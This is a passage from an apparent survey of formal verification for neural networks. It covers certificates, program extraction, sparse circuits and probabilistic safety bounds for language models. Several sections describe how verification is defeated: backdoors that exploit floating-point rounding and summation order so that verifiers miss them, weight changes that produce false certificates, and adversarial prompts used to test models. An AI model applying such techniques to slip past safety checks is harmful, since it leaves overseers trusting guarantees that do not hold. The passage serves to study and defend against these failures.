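The theorem requires error limits that hold for every possible input, but Andric measured the errors on at most ten prompts in the main TinyLlama tests. The stretching factors are also a problem, because his upper limits for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Even if the model had only these five blocks, the theorem would allow a final error of about 6 × 10¹⁸, whereas the largest difference he observed in the full model was 2.13.

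The replacements are also no easier to understand than the originals, because BlockCert copies the weights unchanged. For the same reason, a TinyLlama assembled from them predicts text as well as the original. Andric acknowledges that the certificates are evidence about the tested prompts and that the format does not show what the weights mean.

### Turning a network into a program

Another option is to extract the algorithm as ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, which does this automatically for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next.

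To add two binary numbers, for example, a network must remember whether to carry a 1. Michaud and colleagues found that the network's hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current output bit and the carry bit. MIPS tries all 24 ways to label the four clusters with two bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For networks that store whole numbers, MIPS looks for even spacing. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then searches for formulas that reproduce each update and writes them in Python.

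MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo did not solve from examples. The benchmark contained only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so the failures came from the extraction. A task counted as solved if the extracted program was always correct when tested, which does not prove that the program and the network agree on every input. An engineer who keeps the network still needs that proof, but one who deploys the program instead can use ordinary software verification.

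More recent work applies the idea to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a design called the Discrete Transformer. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces individual attention heads, the units that compute attention patterns, with short programs. It reports that many heads in current language models can be replaced with little change in behaviour. This is an experimental finding, not a proof, and the rest of each model remains an ordinary network.

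### Networks with few connections

A network may also be easier to understand if it is trained to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

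For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task when every other neuron is fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicts code equally well. One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects the opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

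Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists. To illustrate, two open brackets among 8 symbols give an average of 0.25, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which may fall below the threshold. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Understanding the network led to these counterexamples and also explained them, which a falsifier's counterexample does not do.

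Gao and colleagues give no proof for their circuits. They set every unexplained part of the network to its average value, whereas a proof, as Gross and colleagues describe it, sets each of those parts to its worst possible value. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A proof would have to show that the other 32 cannot change the answer.

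Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Interpreting each of three circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, took about a day. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they concede that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

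Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary transformer. Sparsity might help with proofs even if nobody understands the network, since Xiao and colleagues found that it made ordinary image classifiers easier to verify.

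### Whether proofs need understanding

There are two positions on whether opacity hinders strong proofs. The first is that proving much about a network's overall behaviour requires understanding the network. Gross and colleagues argue that similar training can produce very different weights, so a proof based only on the architecture ignores too much. Yip and colleagues add that any part nobody has analysed could cause unexpected behaviour.

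The second position is that bounds and architecture already give proofs without anyone having to understand how the network works. ART made all 45 ACAS Xu networks provably safe, LipNeXt uses a two-billion-parameter model to certify classifications of photographs, and HardNet's output layer enforces its constraints whatever the earlier layers compute. The table compares what each approach has achieved.

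| Property | Bounds and architecture | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an image do not change its label | Proofs for very large networks | No proofs so far in this work |
| A rule about a few measured inputs, such as φ₂ | Proofs for whole input sets | Not needed |
| A fixed constraint on the output | Guaranteed by construction | Not needed |
| A minimum accuracy over all possible inputs | Feasible if the input set is small enough to test or divide up | Proofs for one-layer networks on arithmetic tasks |
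| A rule about a concept such as "pedestrian" | Only as far as a trained characterizer recognises the concept | No proofs so far in this work |

The second position is clearly right about the first three rows. Understanding the network has the best chance of helping in the fourth, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, while a learned algorithm may stay the same.

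The last row is difficult for both. Reading a network might reveal which neurons respond to pedestrians, but those neurons may not respond to every pedestrian, so a proof about them would have the same gap as one that relies on a characterizer.

The two approaches also overlap. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. This method works only on networks that the verifiers can handle. Certified training makes a network easier for a bounding method to analyze without making it understandable to a person.

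A direct comparison on the same task could settle part of the dispute. Gross and colleagues have already applied their proofs to 604 transformers with inputs of other lengths. The remaining step would be to train the same kind of transformer with proven bounds, on inputs too long for brute force, and measure the accuracy a verifier can guarantee with the same amount of computation. If the verifier matched the hand-written proofs, understanding the network would be unnecessary even for proving accuracy over all inputs. If it guaranteed almost nothing while the hand-written proofs still gave useful guarantees, that would be the first clear evidence for the first position.

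The result would be stronger evidence about large models if the networks had several layers, where errors without a known pattern build up. Gross et al., Wu et al. and Yip et al. all explained ordinarily trained networks. Training could instead penalise whatever the explanation leaves out, much as certified training lowers interval bounds. If short proofs worked only for networks trained this way, understanding a network would not be enough to produce one, and designers would still have to design the network from the start to be easy to prove things about.

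## What the guarantee covers in a deployed system

When a verifier proves that a network satisfies a property, the theorem is about a mathematical function on real numbers. A product that uses the network can still fail, because its program only approximates this function, its inputs come from other software, and it is used in situations that the property does not cover.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

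Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴, and the calculation 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1.

The order of the steps also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once.

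Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors out of these differences. They gave an MNIST network an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and connected it so that an unexpected result changes the network's answers. One of their networks has an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another has an accuracy of 0.11% when it processes images one at a time and 98.11% when it processes them in batches of ten on the same graphics processor.

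Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of three backdoors that depend on order. The latter adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. In that order the sum is 512, but if the huge number comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the sum is 0. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered this backdoor, so it shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed failure.

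Verifying the network in exact arithmetic does not guarantee the property in the deployed system, because that system does not use exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are reliable if the deployed system always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They do not offer a tool that does this.

Rounding can also make a proof false without a backdoor. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used example inputs to show that two verifiers were unsound for this reason. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured the effect of rounding on Lipschitz certificates. He tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. On three ordinarily trained networks, he found false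 certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, far below the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

Murray then acted as an attacker who controls the weights. He added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. However, 32-bit floating-point numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart, so 0.3 is effectively rounded to 0.3125. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

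Murray's remedy requires a larger gap between the class scores, one that exceeds the change permitted by the Lipschitz constant plus an allowance for the worst rounding error anywhere within the radius. The check takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recover most of those lost. Murray tested it only on fully connected networks, which are much simpler than LipNeXt.

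### Bugs in the verifier

A false proof is hard to notice if no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou claimed to have proved every instance of a transformer benchmark, and these claims turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built a benchmark of false properties whose counterexamples they had planted themselves:

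1. They generate a random input, give it one of two labels and draw a box around it.
2. They choose a point near a corner of the box and train the network to give the wrong label there, by a margin of only about 0.01.
3. At the same time, adversarial training teaches the network to give the right label at the other points in the box. These two aims conflict, so training reuses the attack points from the last 300 passes instead of only the newest.
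4. They attack the finished network from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, run a second set of attacks, and keep only the counterexamples that all the attacks miss.

This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified point, which explains why attacks miss them. The benchmark also contains inputs without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

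The table shows how many of the false properties each tool claimed to have proved.

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou (2023 version) | 29 | Tanh and transformers |
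| Marabou (2024 version) | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they use the same software library to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The library assumed that the layer always moves by exactly one patch width, and it returned wrong bounds without warning when a network used a different step. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the way it works with an outside solver.

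Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. A score of zero doesn't prove that a verifier is correct either, because a tool that proves less has fewer chances to be wrong. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the transformers. On the simplest image networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the properties without a planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%. Some verifiers write out each proof so that a separate program can check it, but Zhou and colleagues note that such a checking method works only for the verifier it was built for.

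### From the engineer's rule to the verifier's query

A correct verifier can still prove the wrong property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that training and verification usually rely on separate statements of the property, and that no software ensures they match. Researchers have found mismatches even for robustness.

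One definition of robustness requires the class scores to change by no more than some δ, while another requires the top class to stay the same. Let δ be 1. If the scores change from (5, 1) to (9, 0), the top class stays the same, but the scores change by about 4.1. If they change from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), they change by only about 0.14, but the top class is different. A network that training has made robust under one definition can therefore fail verification under the other.

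The standard file format for properties, VNN-LIB, adds another risk. A VNN-LIB file describes the violations the verifier should search for, so an engineer has to negate each rule by hand. For φ₂, the file must describe encounters in which "clear of conflict" has the highest score. If the engineer enters the rule itself, the verifier returns a "counterexample" that obeys it. Such errors are easy to overlook because a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

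Cordeiro and colleagues want engineers to write each property once, in a language that software then translates for both training and verification. Two prototypes, CAISAR and Vehicle, already provide more readable languages for specifications.

The guarantee also depends on the code around the network. Engineers write rules in feet and degrees, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers. If the conversion code divides the distance by the wrong constant, a proof of φ₂ covers the wrong encounters. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Vehicle can pass a result about a network to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, so engineers can use it in a proof about the whole system.

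### Inputs that nobody verified

An ACAS Xu rule covers every encounter within its ranges, but robustness proofs cover only small boxes around known images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers would like to cover every input a network will receive in use, but usually can't define those inputs mathematically. Two photographs nearly always differ by more than 2/255 in at least one pixel, so the next photograph a product receives will almost certainly lie outside every verified box.

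Certified accuracy on a test set is a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on new images. If a network is certified on 64.5% of 10,000 test images, the share for new images of the same kind is probably within about one percentage point of that. The estimate does not apply to images of another kind, such as photographs taken in fog. A product can also compute a certificate for each image it receives, which is practical with Lipschitz-limited networks.

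### Certificates for language models

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token and picks one at random according to these probabilities. They are all positive, so every possible reply has some chance of appearing. No one can therefore guarantee that a model using ordinary sampling will never give a harmful reply, so researchers try to bound the probability of one instead. They also need an oracle, a program that decides whether a given reply is acceptable.

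Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute such bounds for one prompt at a time. BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1:

1. BEAVER extends A and finds that the reply ends there with probability 0.75. The complete reply "A" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The oracle accepts it, so the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 0.45.
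2. BEAVER extends B and finds that the reply ends there with probability 0.8. The complete reply "B" has a probability of 0.24. The oracle rejects it, so the probability of an acceptable reply is at most 0.76.
3. The remaining 0.31 belongs to replies that BEAVER has not yet examined. Further steps narrow the gap, and the bounds are valid whenever it stops.

This is branch-and-bound over replies instead of inputs. It uses only the probabilities the model computes and needs no relaxation of the network, so it works on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

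Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 90%, and risky otherwise. If the bounds do not show which it is, they leave the prompt open. They tested 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

| Model | Toxic text | Insecure code |
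|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER certified only 432 of these 3,000 cases as safe, although the share would probably be higher for ordinary prompts. A case can be certified as safe even if one reply in ten is bad. BEAVER cannot yet certify much stricter limits, because it leaves many improbable replies unexamined. For toxic text from the smallest model, the average lower and upper bounds were 68.4% and 90.8%, which left about 22% of the probability unresolved.

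The replies were also short, at most 32 tokens, and the number of replies to examine grows rapidly with length. Each prompt took about two minutes. The verdicts are only as reliable as the oracles, which were another neural network for toxic text and a set of pattern-matching rules for code.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In two such models, when the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% and 49% of cases. The final answer therefore needs its own check, even when the code in the reasoning is secure.

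Finding rare harmful replies requires a more targeted search. If 1,000 sampled replies are all harmless, the standard statistical method gives 99% confidence only that the chance of harm is below about 0.5%, and its lower bound is zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal values on harmful and harmless replies and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful ones. They then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful replies they find. The total is a sound lower bound on the chance of harm even if the steering works badly, so it can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but can't prove that it is safe.

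All these bounds apply to individual prompts, while an attacker can try any prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a bound for every possible prompt by adding a second model. This guide model learns only from texts on the permitted topic, such as medical questions, and never sees the user's prompt. The system, called VALID, works as follows:

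1. The main model proposes a reply y of N tokens.
2. VALID accepts y if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability G(y), where k is a constant that the developer chooses.
3. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in total. If every attempt fails, VALID declines to answer.

An attacker can make the main model very likely to propose y, but VALID then rejects it. The probability that the system returns y is therefore at most

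T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

for any prompt. Take a 20-token reply about tax fraud to which a medical guide gives an average probability of 0.01 per token, so G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 3 and T = 1, the bound is about 10⁻²². For a medical reply with an average of 0.3 per token, the formula gives a number far above 1, so the bound imposes no limit.

This guarantee bounds the probability of one exact reply at a time. There may be a huge number of ways to explain tax fraud in 20 tokens, and the sum of their bounds can exceed 1. Emde and colleagues therefore check their bounds on a finite collection of off-topic replies. VALID also doesn't protect against wrong medical advice, because that advice is on topic. In one of their tests, the main model had about 2 billion parameters and the guide had 33.7 million.

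### Proofs about the world

These results are far from a proof that an AI system will not help anyone make a weapon. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for proofs of this kind. The AI system would have to supply a proof with each program or design it produces, and a simple checker would reject anything whose proof is missing or wrong. This approach does not require understanding a neural network, and because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people need not trust the system that wrote it. They would also build such checks into hardware, so that chips in data centres would run only certified programs and a machine that makes DNA would not work without a proof of safety.

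Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the general form of such a guarantee. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

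The backup controller that brakes a car already has a guarantee of this form, and its world model includes little more than the car's speed and braking power.

Critics object that proving a property of a world model does not prove that the real world has that property. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their result covered only the computer's logic, so a short circuit could still have ruined the landing. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

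The objection is strongest for biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a world model that predicts what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the knowledge required as "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

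Harm is also difficult to define, for the same reason that nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Even for conventional software, engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but they can't easily prove that it never harms another computer. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, so the proof would have to cover every system the program could reach.

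Supporters reply that engineers can design new systems with proofs in mind instead of verifying arbitrary ones. They expect AI to make this much easier by writing the proofs. They also argue that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models based on those laws. Critics answer that nobody can calculate from the laws how a body or a society will behave. Engineers rely on measurements and on approximations that each suit one problem.

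Some supporters defend the narrower goal of protecting software, encryption and hardware against attacks by AI systems. This is much more realistic, because a program's code is fully known and its specification can be exact. An AI system could still cause harm by other means. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but rejects it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

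The two sides therefore disagree less about proofs than about which dangers people can describe precisely enough for a proof. A rule about computer code can be exact, but a rule about disease or misinformation depends on a model that may be wrong in ways no verifier can detect. AI developers, including OpenAI in September 2026, now speak of safety cases, which are structured arguments, not proofs, that a system is safe enough to use.
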